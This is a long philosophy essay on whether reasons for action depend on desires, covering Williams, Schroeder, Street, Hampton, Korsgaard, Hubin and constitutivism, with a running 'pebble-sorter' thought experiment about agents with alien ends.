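Williams thinks we can still criticize bad people. We can call a man cruel or selfish, or tell him that things would be much nicer if he were different. But Williams dismisses the suggestion that the man is irrational as "bluff".

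Philosophers who believe in external reasons can resist the argument by holding that a belief about what is worth doing can motivate someone without an earlier desire. They can also question what a reason is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that a reason for an action might explain why the action is a good thing to do, rather than explain anyone's behaviour. On that reading, the fact that a child is drowning can be a reason to rescue her even if the person on the bank is unmoved by it.

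Williams's example also helps his case here. Few readers think that family tradition gave Owen much reason to enlist, so it is easy to agree that he had none. We would be slower to agree if his relatives were asking him to save a cousin from drowning.

Michael Smith hoped to keep the link between reasons and desires while still giving everyone the same reasons. He thought that if all agents had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would converge on the same desires. If so, we could get from what each agent now wants to what every agent ought to want. Richard Joyce replies that people's final desires will depend on the desires they started with. The same would presumably be true of the sorters.

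In *Neo-Humean rationality and two types of principles*, Strandberg similarly argues that Smith needs a principle of deliberation that could lead such different agents to converge in their desires. Strandberg suggests that a principle of coherence might support the same desire in everyone, even if an agent who applied it could fail to acquire that desire. This would allow for moral reasons that don't vary with what people actually want. Strandberg outlines a candidate that extends instrumental rationality. The extension would have to add a lot, since ordinary instrumental rationality doesn't favour any particular end.

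### Schroeder on reasons from any desire at all

Schroeder's theory is more permissive than Williams's. *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (Schroeder 2010) starts with two people invited to a party, Ronnie, who likes dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. Because people will be dancing there, Ronnie has a reason to go that Bradley lacks, and a difference in their psychology seems to explain why. If desires explain some reasons in this way, a theory on which they explain all reasons would be simpler.

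Schroeder holds, roughly, that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote the object of one of their desires, and that an action promotes something if it makes that thing more likely than doing nothing would.

On this account, any desire can give an agent a reason. If a man wants to drink a saucer of mud (a stock example among critics of such theories), he has a reason to drink it. Schroeder thinks such results look much less bad once we distinguish having a reason from having a weighty one. A reason can be so weak that it would be misleading to mention it. He also denies that the weight of a reason is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so a faint desire can support a weighty reason to do something one would much rather not do.

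This means that everyone could, in principle, have some of the same reasons. If an action would promote every possible desire, then everyone has a reason to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is pessimistic about finding enough such actions. Some possible agents have desires that would give them no reason to keep a promise to someone who can't retaliate, or to confess to a crime after a court has convicted someone else.

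Even where the strategy works, it may not establish what a derivation needs. Suppose that saving a drowning child would slightly raise the chance of more correct heaps, since she might grow up to sort pebbles. A sorter would then have a reason to save her, but not necessarily a reason to value her life for its own sake.

### "It is your child"

Different people have different reasons, but this alone does not show that reasons depend on what people want, because a reason can be relative to an agent in two ways.

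Suppose two children are drowning, and one is the daughter of a man on the bank. The fact that she is his child is a reason for him to swim to her first, but not a reason for the stranger beside him. This reason refers to him, but it doesn't follow that he has it only because he loves her. Even if he had never cared about his daughter, most of us would still think that he had a special reason to save her, and that this is part of what makes his indifference so bad.

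Ronnie's reason, by contrast, is that there will be dancing. This doesn't mention Ronnie or his desires, yet it counts in favour of going only because of what he is like. Schroeder treats Ronnie's desire to dance as a background condition for the reason, not as the reason itself, so Ronnie can simply think about the dancing when he decides to go.

A value-based theorist can therefore accept that parents have reasons strangers lack while denying that these reasons depend on the parents' desires. Ronnie's case doesn't clearly require a desire-based explanation either. Perhaps he has a reason to go to the party because he would enjoy it and Bradley wouldn't. His reason would then depend on his psychology, but he could have it without wanting to go, or even without wanting to enjoy himself. Defenders of desire-based theories answer that nearly everybody wants enjoyment. To decide between the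 two explanations, we would need to consider someone who would enjoy the party but has no desire that going would serve. Such people are rare, and philosophers' intuitions about them differ.

### Street's constructivism

In Sharon Street's Humean constructivism, an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own judgements about what counts as a reason for what. Street also calls these judgements the agent's values, and they are closer to convictions than to desires. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. In slightly plainer words, what makes X a reason for A to do Y is that the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgements about reasons.

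*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains the theory using Street's example of two very simple organisms. One values only its own survival, and the other values only its own death. Neither value is correct or incorrect, because neither organism has any other value to judge it by. But each value sets a standard for what its organism has reason to do. If they find a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows the plant is poisonous.

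An agent with several values can also be wrong about one of them, because that value may fail when judged by the rest. Street describes a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, and she is allergic to them. Street resolves the conflict in favour of the long life, on the grounds that this value is more deeply hers and many of her other values support it.

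Street argues that the rules scrutiny has to follow are part of what judging is, rather than norms that hold for everyone whatever they value. Just as someone without a child isn't a parent, someone who "judges" that she has conclusive reason to get home tonight, but knowingly "judges" that she has no reason to take the only train, isn't really making a judgement about reasons. On this view, a person can't break the instrumental principle, and Finlay argued something similar about intentions.

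Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard think certain moral conclusions follow from every possible standpoint. Street thinks they don't, and that humans have similar reasons only because they happen to have similar values and circumstances. On her view, a coherent sorter would be right that it has most reason to sort pebbles.

### Caligula, future Tuesdays and a drowning child

Some people are unwilling to say the same about extremely cruel humans. Allan Gibbard (1999) imagines a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to inflict as much suffering on others as possible, is perfectly coherent, and has no false beliefs. Street's theory implies that he has most reason to torture people, and she accepts this.

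The case is troubling because three attractive claims conflict: that torture is wrong for Caligula whatever he wants, that a person has a reason not to do what is wrong for them, and that a person's reasons all depend on what that person wants or values. Mackie and Gilbert Harman rejected the first. Mackie concluded that nothing is really wrong in the sense that morality requires, and Harman that wrongness is relative to the people who have reasons to act accordingly. Foot rejected the second in 1972. Value-based theorists keep the first two and reject the third.

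Street argues in defence that these "ideally coherent eccentrics" no longer seem mistaken once we imagine them properly. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street on a woman who values a trim figure above everything else and is starving herself to death for it. Unlike real anorexics, who have other values and usually false beliefs, this woman has no deeper value by which her aim is stupid or unworthy. Street thinks that if long conversations with her confirmed this, we might tell her to go for it and do "whatever floats your boat".

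Street applies the same method to Parfit's most famous eccentric, a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a lesser pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought him plainly irrational.

In one version of the story, the man's indifference ends when Tuesday begins, and he then bitterly regrets the arrangement. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week, and we may worry more about how he treats that person than about his rationality. To avoid this complication, Street describes a man called Indy, who stays indifferent all through Tuesday. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain each week on that day, much as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning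 coals. He feels the pain but it doesn't trouble him, so scheduling the operation for a Tuesday looks quite sensible.

According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Indy looks sensible because he isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out what day it was by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. He simply prefers to have pain when he won't suffer from it, as anyone would. A proper test needs a man whose experiences are the same on every day of the week and who cares about the date as such. So the post gives Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

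- On Tuesday, the machine makes him suffer intensely. It also convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine makes him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts much more suffering because of the day it falls on, and he no longer looks reasonable.

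Street could still say that a man who chooses Tuesday makes no mistake, since nothing in the example shows that his values conflict. But she can't defend him by describing him more fully, because a fuller description would only make it clearer how much he will suffer. The realist has no further argument that the choice is irrational and is relying on our intuition about it, although that intuition is strong.

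The case of the starving woman has a similar limitation. We can bear to tell her "Go for it" because she is harming only herself, but nobody wants to say it to Caligula, however long the conversation. Street can reply that we don't have to encourage him, since our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him whether or not he has any reason to stop. But we can't say that he is overlooking something about his victims that counts against what he does to them.

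The bystander who lets a child drown has no grand or unusual aims. He could save her without sacrificing anything, but he doesn't want to. Defenders of desire-based theories can often find a desire he has overlooked. In later work, Williams suggested that blame can be useful even when a person has no internal reason to behave better, because most people want others to respect them. By blaming the bystander, we may give him a reason he didn't have. Finlay treats "reason" much as he treats "ought". Among people who care about the child, her danger counts as a reason for anyone to save her, but the bystander can ignore it without being irrational.

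These replies probably cover most real bystanders. But if this one has no desire that a rescue would serve and doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, then on every desire-based view her drowning gives him no reason to act. Many philosophers think this refutes those views. Others find it a sad but unsurprising fact about a man who cares for nobody. The dispute is partly over whether he must be making a mistake for our criticism of him to be correct. The desire-based theorist thinks it is accurate and sufficient to call him callous.

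### People without a coherent set of values

Eccentrics are a problem for desire-based theories because they are coherent, but incoherent people raise a different problem. Suppose someone prefers soup to salad, salad to a sandwich, and the sandwich to soup. No utility function can represent these preferences, because soup would need a higher utility than itself. If reasons were literally relative to an agent's utility function, this person would have no reason to do anything, even to get out of the way of a bus.

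Street's theory faces a more local version of the problem, which *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates with an example. Suppose you are in a café and judge that you ought to have lunch, and the choice is between soup and salad. You also judge that, all things considered, you ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that you ought to have the salad and not the soup. You hold both views at once and know that they conflict. On Street's account of judging, neither then counts as a real judgement, so neither can give you a reason. It seems to follow that you have no reason to order either, although both are tasty and cheap.

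Street could look elsewhere for a reason, but one is surprisingly hard to find. Considering how deeply you hold each judgement helped with the chili, but it doesn't help here, because neither judgement matters much to you. You still judge that you ought to have lunch, and having either the soup or the salad is necessary for that. This gives you a reason to have one or the other, but not to have the soup in particular. A principle that supported every *sufficient* means would give you a reason to have the soup, but it would also give a hungry person a reason to commit suicide, since that ends hunger too. If that person sincerely judged that there was no reason to do so, a trivial judgement would overrule a deeply held one.

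Diners this confused must be very rare. But Street takes unlikely cases seriously, and her defence of the eccentrics doesn't work here. We could tell the starving woman to go ahead because she was consistent. The diner, however, needs help choosing, and we would naturally point out that both dishes are good.

Conflicts between values are common even among people who are less confused. Street resolves them by giving priority to deeper values, but Greif doubts that her theory entitles her to this rule. Suppose Joe values long-term health more than smoking, but concludes from his love of smoking that he needn't live so long. He may be reasoning badly, but he is surely still valuing something, so the rule can't be part of what valuing is. It would have to be an independent norm, which Street's theory doesn't allow. Without the rule, Joe's reasons depend on which value he happens to consider first.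 This objection is serious because the theory needs some such rule whenever values conflict.

Greif also argues that Street can't distinguish breaking with one's values from changing them. For example, Alex might know that his plans for old age require good health, yet say "To hell with it!" and light another cigarette. Greif thinks Street's theory gives us no way to tell whether Alex has misjudged what matters to him or his health now matters to him less, so Street can't call this a mistake. Street could reply that there may be a fact about what Alex values even if we can't easily discover it. His behaviour next week, or his reaction to a bad X-ray, would be some evidence.

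Regret raises a different difficulty. Suppose Alex once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, and had no relevant false beliefs and no other values that counted decisively against membership. He has since changed completely and thinks he should never have joined. According to Greif, Street must say that Alex is wrong, because at the time he had no conclusive reason to stay out. Greif infers that a constructivist also can't judge a future self with very different values, or correctly decide whether to become that person. This second conclusion seems too strong. If Alex values equality today, he has a reason today to avoid becoming a racist again, whatever he would think afterwards. But the problem with regret remains, because Alex thinks he had reason to stay out of the Klan, and doesn't just wish that he had.

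Finally, the theory may apply to itself. If "all reasons depend on the agent's values" is a judgement about reasons, then by Street's account it can be true only relative to someone's standpoint, and a realist can answer that it is false relative to her own. Street replies that every standpoint, including the realist's, supports constructivism because of an argument about how evolution shaped our values. Guardo points out that this reply conflicts with Street's view that reasons for belief also depend on an agent's values. The evolutionary argument assumes that we should prefer scientific hypotheses that are simpler and explain more. Someone with odd enough values might have no reason to prefer them, and could remain a realist without making any mistake by her own standards.

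Guardo doesn't think this is a serious problem for Street. Actual realists accept the usual scientific standards, so the argument can still work against them. And constructivism may not be a judgement about reasons, in which case it could be true even if some people have no reason to believe it.

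## Arguing from the authority of means-end reasoning

Desire-based theories allow that a person's ends can give her reasons to take the means. Some philosophers think this already concedes too much. The principle that people ought to take the means to their ends applies to them whatever they desire, so no particular desire seems to explain it. Anyone who accepts this instrumental principle has therefore apparently accepted an "ought" that no desire supplies, and can't reject other "oughts" merely because no desire supplies them.

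Jean Hampton used this argument to defend the possibility of categorical imperatives. Christine Korsgaard drew the stronger conclusion that nobody would be required to take the means to their ends unless reason also required people to have certain ends. If she is right, a premise about means does lead to a conclusion about ends.

### An "ought" that no desire supplies

In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Hampton opposes philosophers and social scientists who find categorical imperatives mysterious. They ask how an "ought" could have authority over someone who doesn't care about anything that obeying it would achieve. They see no mystery in "you ought to leave now if you want to catch the train". Hampton thinks they should. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

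1. Someone who keeps an end but won't take what she knows to be the necessary means is making a mistake, whatever the end is.
2. Her desire for the end doesn't explain why this is a mistake. The traveller on the sofa still wants to catch the train, but wanting this is one thing and being under an "ought" is another.
3. A further desire to take the means to one's ends doesn't explain it either, because someone who lacked that desire would be making the same mistake.
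4. So the instrumental "ought" has an authority that doesn't come from desire.
5. The complaint against categorical imperatives was that no "ought" could have such authority. That complaint counts against the instrumental principle too, or it counts against neither.

Finlay, who rejects the argument, grants the point about further desires. Evolution might have given everyone a desire to take the means to their ends, but that would be a contingent fact about us, and the requirement to do so doesn't seem contingent.

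Hampton doesn't try to make this authority less strange. According to Finlay, she calls it "metaphysically occult". She thinks her opponents depend on it too, even when they adopt a scientific view of the world, presumably because they believe that people ought to follow the evidence.

The comparison with means-end reasoning removes one objection to categorical imperatives without showing that there are any. Someone who accepts the instrumental principle can't reject a categorical imperative just for having a feature that the principle shares, but whoever proposes the imperative still has to show that it holds. The comparison also can't give categorical imperatives more authority than the instrumental principle has. Kolodny doubted that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. If he is right, putting morality on the same footing as coherence doesn't yet give anyone a reason to be moral.

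### Korsgaard's argument for required ends

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, introduces Korsgaard's worry with a king from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king claims that even the sun obeys him, but when asked for a sunset, he consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight. Nobody disobeys him, because he commands only what will happen anyway.

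Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, thinks Hume's followers turn the instrumental principle into a command of this sort. She reads Hume as identifying a person's end with what he wants most, and what he wants most with what he actually does. On this reading, whatever he does counts as following the principle, so it can't guide him. Her later lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) makes a similar point about advice. If nobody could knowingly fail to take the means to their ends, "you ought to see a dentist" would only be a prediction that you would go once you understood what your tooth needed.

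Her 1997 argument, in outline, is this:

1. A principle can tell people what they ought to do only if they could fail to follow it.
2. If a person's ends are just whatever she in fact pursues, she can't knowingly fail to take the means to them.
3. So her ends must be able to differ from what she is about to pursue.
4. When they do differ, the instrumental principle can find fault with her only if she ought to pursue her end and not whatever is tempting her away from it.
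5. She can accept this only if she thinks there is a reason for the end, so that it is in some sense good. **(Here "having an end" becomes "holding that the end is good".)**
6. The instrumental principle doesn't supply reasons for ends. It only tells people to take the means to them.
7. So there must be other principles that direct people to adopt certain ends. Without them, there could be no requirement to take the means to any end.

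If the argument works, it is incoherent to hold, as many people do, that practical reason requires nothing of us beyond taking the means to our ends.

Korsgaard gives the example of a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when the moment comes. If her end is whatever she actually pursues, she has done nothing wrong, since walking away is an effective means of avoiding the ride. To find fault with her, we must say that riding it was still her end. Korsgaard sees two ways to do this. We could say that a person's ends are what she has reason to want, which openly goes beyond the instrumental principle. Or we could say that they are what she "really wants", rather than what she wants in a moment of panic. Korsgaard thinks this also goes beyond the principle, because it assumes that people ought to do what they really want even when something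 else tempts them.

### From having an end to thinking it good

Most of the argument's difficulties come from step 5. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong, 2012) quotes Korsgaard's explanation of it. To get a reason from the instrumental principle, you must "take the act of your own will to be normative for you". She means that by willing an end you give it a standing that a mere urge lacks, and so "in a sense" make it good, not that you need some further reason for the end.

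Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls this a normative interpretation of choice. The interpretation is open to doubt, because a man can carefully plan an affair while believing that he shouldn't have one. He has chosen his end, and he would be incoherent if he refused to do what he knew it required, but he doesn't seem to think that the affair is good. Korsgaard could reply that he must see *something* good in it, such as the excitement. But that may be true of nearly everything people choose, so we can't infer from it which ends anyone is required to have.

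Even if everyone who wills an end holds it to be good, it doesn't follow that the end *is* good, because people can be wrong about what is good. Many good ends are also optional, such as learning the cello. If we say that willing an end is enough to make it good, we avoid the problem of error, but then a murderer's end is good too. Korsgaard argues elsewhere that anyone who values anything must also value her own humanity, roughly her capacity to choose ends. Without an argument of that kind, the reasoning from 5 to 7 has a gap.

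Korsgaard's argument is more effective against people who accept prudence but reject morality. Many economists and some philosophers think that reason requires each of us to maximise the satisfaction of our own desires, and that this requirement is just an application of the instrumental principle. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard replies that the instrumental principle doesn't determine what our ends should be, so it can't require an addict to prefer his overall happiness to the heroin he wants now. One might object that the addict doesn't "really" want the heroin. Korsgaard finds this hilarious as a claim about human psychology, and anyone who thinks that the addict ought to want something else has already accepted a requirement about ends.

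### Korsgaard on Kant's error

Kant believed that categorical imperatives needed a special justification and that hypothetical ones didn't. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that hypothetical imperatives need one too.

She thinks he made an unfair comparison. He used "hypothetical imperative" to mean only the clause "you ought to exercise", which applies to people who will to be healthy, and compared it with unconditional demands such as "you ought to make only promises which you intend to keep". But the whole sentence "if you will to be healthy, you ought to exercise" applies to everyone, or at least to every rational being with a body like ours. The general principle behind it, that people must take the means to the ends they will, also applies to everyone and isn't itself hypothetical.

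Kant also thought that the motive for following a hypothetical imperative comes from the desire for the end. You exercise because you want to be healthy, whereas it is unclear what could move you to do your duty when you would rather not. Korsgaard replies that desires and instrumental reasons can come apart in both directions. If you had a duty to stay healthy, you would have a reason to exercise even if you didn't care about your health. And if you desire something that you can't will, because it is morally wrong, you have no reason to take the means to it. On her view, willing the end gives you the reason, provided that both the end and the means are permissible. (That proviso takes care of Kant's poisoner, but an argument meant to *establish* which ends are permissible can't help itself to it.)

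She traces both kinds of imperative to what it is to will something, which is to set yourself to cause it. A cause must have effects, so you must take means that work. The effects must also be your own doing, so you must act on a principle you choose yourself. She says Kant still had to prove that the principles you ought to choose are the ones you would take to be laws for anyone in your circumstances.

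Korsgaard thinks Kant argued that a law binding every rational being must be a law because of its own universal form. If the rule about promises held only because God commands it, for example, it would bind only those who must obey God. A law that binds every rational being can't depend on such a condition. But she notes that "universal form" has two senses, which Kant never separates. A principle may be one that everyone *could* act on, or one that everyone *must* act on. A principle that passes only the weaker test is permissible but not required.

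Korsgaard also responds to the doubt that moral principles ever move us. She argues that we could equally doubt that the instrumental principle does, since all we experience is one thought following another. Suppose you know that a device in your brain will determine everything you think today. You decide to work, suspect that the device made you decide this, and go shopping instead, but then you suspect the device again. Trying to outguess it won't help you choose, so you have to ignore it and decide as if you were free. Korsgaard concludes that we must regard all the principles of practical reason as binding on us. This seems right whatever those principles turn out to be, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that moral principles are among them.

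Kong disputes an earlier version of this argument as a reading of Kant. Kant held that hypothetical imperatives are analytic and the categorical imperative synthetic, and Kong thinks this distinction makes no sense if both come from the same source. That objection has less force against the 2024 paper, which says openly that Kant made a mistake. Kong's other worry goes beyond interpretation. G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who adopts the end of killing someone and is thereby committed, in some way, to carrying out the means. According to Kong, Korsgaard has to say that the Mafioso automatically wills his plan as a universal law and must therefore give up the killing. Kong thinks this confuses two standards. The standards for hypothetical imperatives are accurate thinking about the world and practical efficiency, and the Mafioso may meet both very well. Moral criticism of him comes from outside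 these standards and has its own authority. If Kong is right, the Mafioso's skill at finding means doesn't commit him to anything about his ends.

### Carroll's tortoise

Part of the case for treating the instrumental principle as special comes from a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise a piece of geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
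- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles proposes D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, and they can go on like this forever.

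Achilles mistakenly treats a rule for drawing conclusions as one more premise. C isn't necessary, because Z already follows from A and B. It isn't sufficient either, because someone who never draws conclusions from premises won't start when given another premise. *Constructivism and particularism* distinguishes seeing that a form of inference is valid from reasoning with it.

The same thing happens with means and ends. Take a traveller who has the end of catching a train and knows that he must leave now, but who isn't at all moved to leave. A desire-based theorist might think that he lacks a desire to be instrumentally rational. So let us give him one, and then another:

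| End | What he knows he must do |
|---|---|
| To catch the train | Leave now |
| To take the means to his ends | Leave now |
| To take the means to the end of taking the means to his ends | Leave now |

In every row he has an end and knows the means, as he did when he first failed to act. Adding a new end won't make him act if he doesn't take the means to his ends, and he doesn't need a new end if he does. This supports Hampton's claim that a further desire can't explain the instrumental "ought".

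Philosophers have drawn different lessons from the regress. In a 1997 paper, James Dreier concluded that the rule about means and ends isn't a hypothetical imperative, since no desire could give you a reason to follow it unless you already followed it. He thought a person who lacked the rule couldn't have reasons at all, but he used this to resist the comparison with morality. Someone who rejects every moral principle can still act for reasons, he argued, so morality doesn't share the rule's special position.

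Peter Railton, writing in the same volume as Dreier and Korsgaard, argued more generally that some part of practical reasoning must be non-hypothetical. His reason was that an agent who deliberates must already give weight to her ends, and giving them weight can't be just another of those ends.

Korsgaard used the regress to argue against realists who regard the instrumental principle as a truth that we first know and then apply. Someone who hears this truth can ask why she should care about it. Applying a truth in action also already involves means-end reasoning, so we would need the principle in order to apply it. Korsgaard concluded that the principle describes what we are doing when we will an end.

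Yudkowsky's *Created Already In Motion* is about how a mind works. His example is a mind that believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling them off is "fuzzle", and also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. The mind won't act unless it has a process, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to its action system. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to act on fuzzle things can't replace that process. One reader objected that the mind would then need a second dynamic to tell it when to run the first. But a dynamic runs in the mind without waiting for an instruction.

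The regress doesn't support any particular end on any of these accounts. If the belief about toddlers were replaced with "if a heap has 8 pebbles, scattering it is fuzzle", the same dynamic would lead the agent to scatter the heap. Dreier's rule and Railton's disposition likewise lead from whatever ends the agent has to the means. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that having to start somewhere doesn't show that you have started in the right place.

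A mind also needs ends from the beginning, or the dynamic would have nothing to work on. But "every agent must have some end" doesn't imply "there is some end that every agent must have", just as "everyone has a mother" doesn't imply that everyone has the same mother.

### Giving up the instrumental principle

Finlay accepts that anyone who believes in the instrumental principle as a command of reason has lost the argument against other such commands. He rejects the principle instead, because he thinks nobody can break it. On his view, when the woman walks away from the roller coaster, she is no longer resolved to ride it.

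Korsgaard could say that her earlier resolution still binds her. Finlay answers with the example of a child who resolves never to make his own children eat vegetables. As an adult, he insists that his daughter eat hers, though he never consciously took the resolution back. He surely isn't irrational. So a past resolution isn't enough to bind someone now, and we need to hear what else is required.

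Finlay can still explain why it seems so obvious that people ought to take the means to their ends. If you don't take the means, you won't get what you want, and that matters from the standpoint of someone who wants it. We can adopt this standpoint without sharing the desire. Someone watching a crime documentary might say, "The murderer should have used a gun!" He is judging the murder by the murderer's own aims, and he doesn't suppose that rationality itself required it to succeed. On this account, each "ought" has authority only for people who care about the end it serves, so a general rule covering all possible ends would have no authority over anyone.

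This reply depends on Finlay's claim that nobody is ever instrumentally irrational, and Broome's man singing in the burning hotel still looks like a counterexample. But one can also resist Korsgaard without making that claim. *Practical Nihilism* describes hers as an argument that we can't stop at the instrumental principle. The paper points out that we could then either accept that some ends are required or deny that there are any requirements at all. Korsgaard accepts required ends because she takes for granted that we can't deny all requirements. If we can, as the paper argues, then her argument is incomplete.

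### Norms without a further ground

Hubin tries to stay where Korsgaard says nobody can. He thinks her real worry is about where reasons come from, and he presents it as a conflict between three claims:

- Practical reason endorses things only as means to an agent's ends.
- Ends can't pass on reasons to the means unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Nobody's ultimate ends are rational or irrational in themselves.

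If all ultimate ends are beyond criticism, and ends must have reasons behind them before they can give reasons for anything else, then there is no reason to do anything. Korsgaard denies the first claim, and Hubin denies the second.

Hubin defends this with a comparison from the philosophy of law. A statute is valid because the legislature passed it in accordance with more basic law. Hans Kelsen argued that we have to presuppose the validity of the most basic rule. H. L. A. Hart thought it was confused to ask what makes that rule valid. The rule sets the standard for valid law in that system, and it exists because people accept it. Likewise, we don't say that we have assumed, but never proved, that the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long. Similarly, Hubin thinks that what a person values for its own sake is a brute fact about her. To call an action "rationally advisable" is just to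 say that it stands in the right relation to those values.

He also thinks it is easy to distinguish someone's ends from what she pursues. Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother, so she tries to keep the peace, but only standing up to her mother would help. We can say she is pursuing the wrong thing without ranking her values, because her mistake is about how to achieve them. Even an ultimate end can be bad to have in this sense. If a healthy relationship is out of reach, and Amelia can't stop wasting effort on it while she values it, she has a reason to stop valuing it. This is an argument from means to a conclusion about an ultimate end, but the reason comes from the other things Amelia wants.

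Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. It is hard to believe that this brute fact about the man's psychology gives him any reason to do it. Hubin agrees, but says that being disposed to do something isn't the same as valuing it, since professors can be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing it. Even if the man is also pleased when radios are on and regrets the ones he missed, Hubin allows that someone may still wonder whether he has a reason. Hubin thinks this is Korsgaard's worry again.

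Hubin's answer is to expect less of reasons. If a committed Nazi asks what would best serve his values, there is a true answer, but Hubin would urge him not to act on it. "Rationally advisable" means advisable from one point of view, which doesn't settle what to do. This makes Hampton's comparison much less attractive, since the instrumental "ought" no longer has the kind of authority she hoped to extend to morality. Another drawback is that the man in the burning hotel has only done badly by one standard among others, when he seems to be making a worse mistake.

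### What a pebble-sorter could accept

Suppose a pebble-sorter has a heap of 8, wants it to be correct, and knows that he must remove a pebble or add some, but won't do either. The other sorters would think him irrational. They could also accept that his desire for a correct heap doesn't explain why he *ought* to act on it. If they did, then given Hampton's argument, they couldn't dismiss "you ought to care whether human beings live" merely because caring would serve none of their ends.

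They could still ask for a reason to believe it. They could also claim that everyone ought to make prime heaps, regardless of what they want, and by the same argument we couldn't dismiss that claim merely because we don't care about heaps.

The sorters would also have no trouble thinking that their end is good. If Korsgaard told them that reason must require certain ends, they would probably agree and say that it requires correct heaps. A sorter could will that everyone should sort pebbles, since there would be more heaps, so his principle seems to pass the weaker of her two tests for universal form. It would pass the stronger one only if everyone were required to sort, and he can't show that just by pointing out that he takes the means to his own ends. We can't use that argument to show that everyone is required to care for human lives either.

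Kant himself thought such an agent was possible. In a passage Korsgaard quotes from *Religion within the Limits of Reason*, he describes a supremely rational being that reflects on the objects of its inclinations, and on the means to them, without suspecting that there is a moral law. Korsgaard cites this as evidence that Kant never fully saw how closely the two kinds of imperative are connected. To show that such an agent is impossible, she needs a premise about what it takes to be an agent.

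## Arguing from what it takes to be an agent

Korsgaard and several other philosophers think they can supply such a premise. They defend constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because they are part of being an agent. If one of these norms required us to value people, a pebble-sorter who cared only about heaps would fail to meet a standard that bound him as an agent, whatever he wanted.

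### Chess and checkmate

The usual illustration is chess. Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, contrasts a player whose bad move lets her opponent checkmate her easily with someone who moves a rook diagonally. The first is playing chess badly, and the second is no longer playing chess. A player's aim matters in much the same way. If a woman moves every piece legally but ignores checkmate and only tries to make pretty patterns on the board, we would say she is doing something other than playing chess, rather than call her a weak player.

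Philosophers therefore call checkmate a constitutive aim of chess, meaning that aiming at it is part of what makes moving the pieces count as playing (leaving aside players who settle for a draw). The aim also sets a standard of success. If moving the knight will bring checkmate closer, a player has a reason to move it, and she can't dismiss that reason by saying she doesn't care about checkmate unless she is ready to stop playing.

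Many constitutivists talk about aims because people can pursue an aim badly. If acting required meeting the standard, nobody could act and fall short of it. Finlay raised a similar problem for the instrumental principle.

According to *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009), constitutivists must show that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what makes someone an agent. They must also show that being an agent isn't optional in the way that chess is, since the rules of chess apply only to people who play it. Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity is the best-known attempt to derive these norms from agency.

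### From valuing heaps to valuing oneself

By "humanity" Korsgaard means, as Kant did, the capacity to set one's own ends by rational choice. The pebble-sorters have that too. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, looks back on an argument she first published in 1986. It goes roughly like this:

1. We can't decide to pursue an end unless we take it to be good.
2. Most of our ends are things we happen to want, and they aren't good in themselves. We make them good by rationally choosing them.
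3. If we treat our choices as able to confer value, we must value ourselves as the ones who choose.
4. Other people have the same capacity, so we must value them too.

The first step is a claim about reflection. Korsgaard thinks that other animals simply act on their desires, while we can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives us a reason. A pebble sorter can do this too. When he feels an urge to scatter a heap, he stops to count it, finds 13 pebbles, which is a correct number, and leaves it alone. If Korsgaard told him that he must think correct heaps are good, he would find that obvious.

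**The second step** is where he would object. Asked what makes a heap of 13 good, he would say that it is correct, not that he chose it. To see that he means this, compare him with someone who likes chocolate. If she lost her taste for it overnight, she might not mind, since there is little point in having chocolate one doesn't want. But a sorter would refuse a pill that ended his interest in pebbles, because taking it would mean fewer correct heaps. He doesn't regard his own caring as the thing that makes heaps worth building. (Most parents feel much the same about pills that would end their interest in their children.)

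Korsgaard answers that nothing has value in this free-standing way. Whatever the sorter points to, we can ask what makes it a source of reasons, and she thinks realists end the questioning only by insisting that they have found something that needs no explanation. That may be a fair complaint, but it leaves the sorter with two ways to give up his realism. He could decide that his choices confer value on heaps, or that nothing does and he just wants them. Hubin takes roughly the second view of everyone's ultimate ends.

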